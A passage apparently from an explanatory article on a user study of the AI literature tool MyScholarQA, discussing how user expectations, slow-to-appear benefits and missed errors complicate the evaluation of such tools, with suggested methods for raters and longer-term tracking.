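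Users' expectations also affect their choices. One participant avoided more complex actions until the tool had shown it "understood the basics". Someone who studied only those choices might have thought the participant wanted a simple report. It would help to ask users to describe what they want before they see any response, then rate the response against both that description and their current view. Giving raters and model judges the same description, much as Peng proposed, would show whether they fail because they lack information or because they use it badly.

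Some benefits take longer to appear. One participant said the tool could be "a great timesaver", but the researchers did not measure whether it saved time. Balepur and colleagues recommend following users for longer and recording their behavior, such as how long they take on a task and which citations they open.

Users can also miss errors when they don't know the answer to their own request. MyScholarQA highlighted the parts of a report that carried out each action. When it highlighted nothing for an action, some users assumed that no relevant research existed, though the tool might have failed to find it. They could have rated the report as satisfactory and then repeated published work. A specialist could catch that error by checking the literature, but would still need to ask the user what the report was for.
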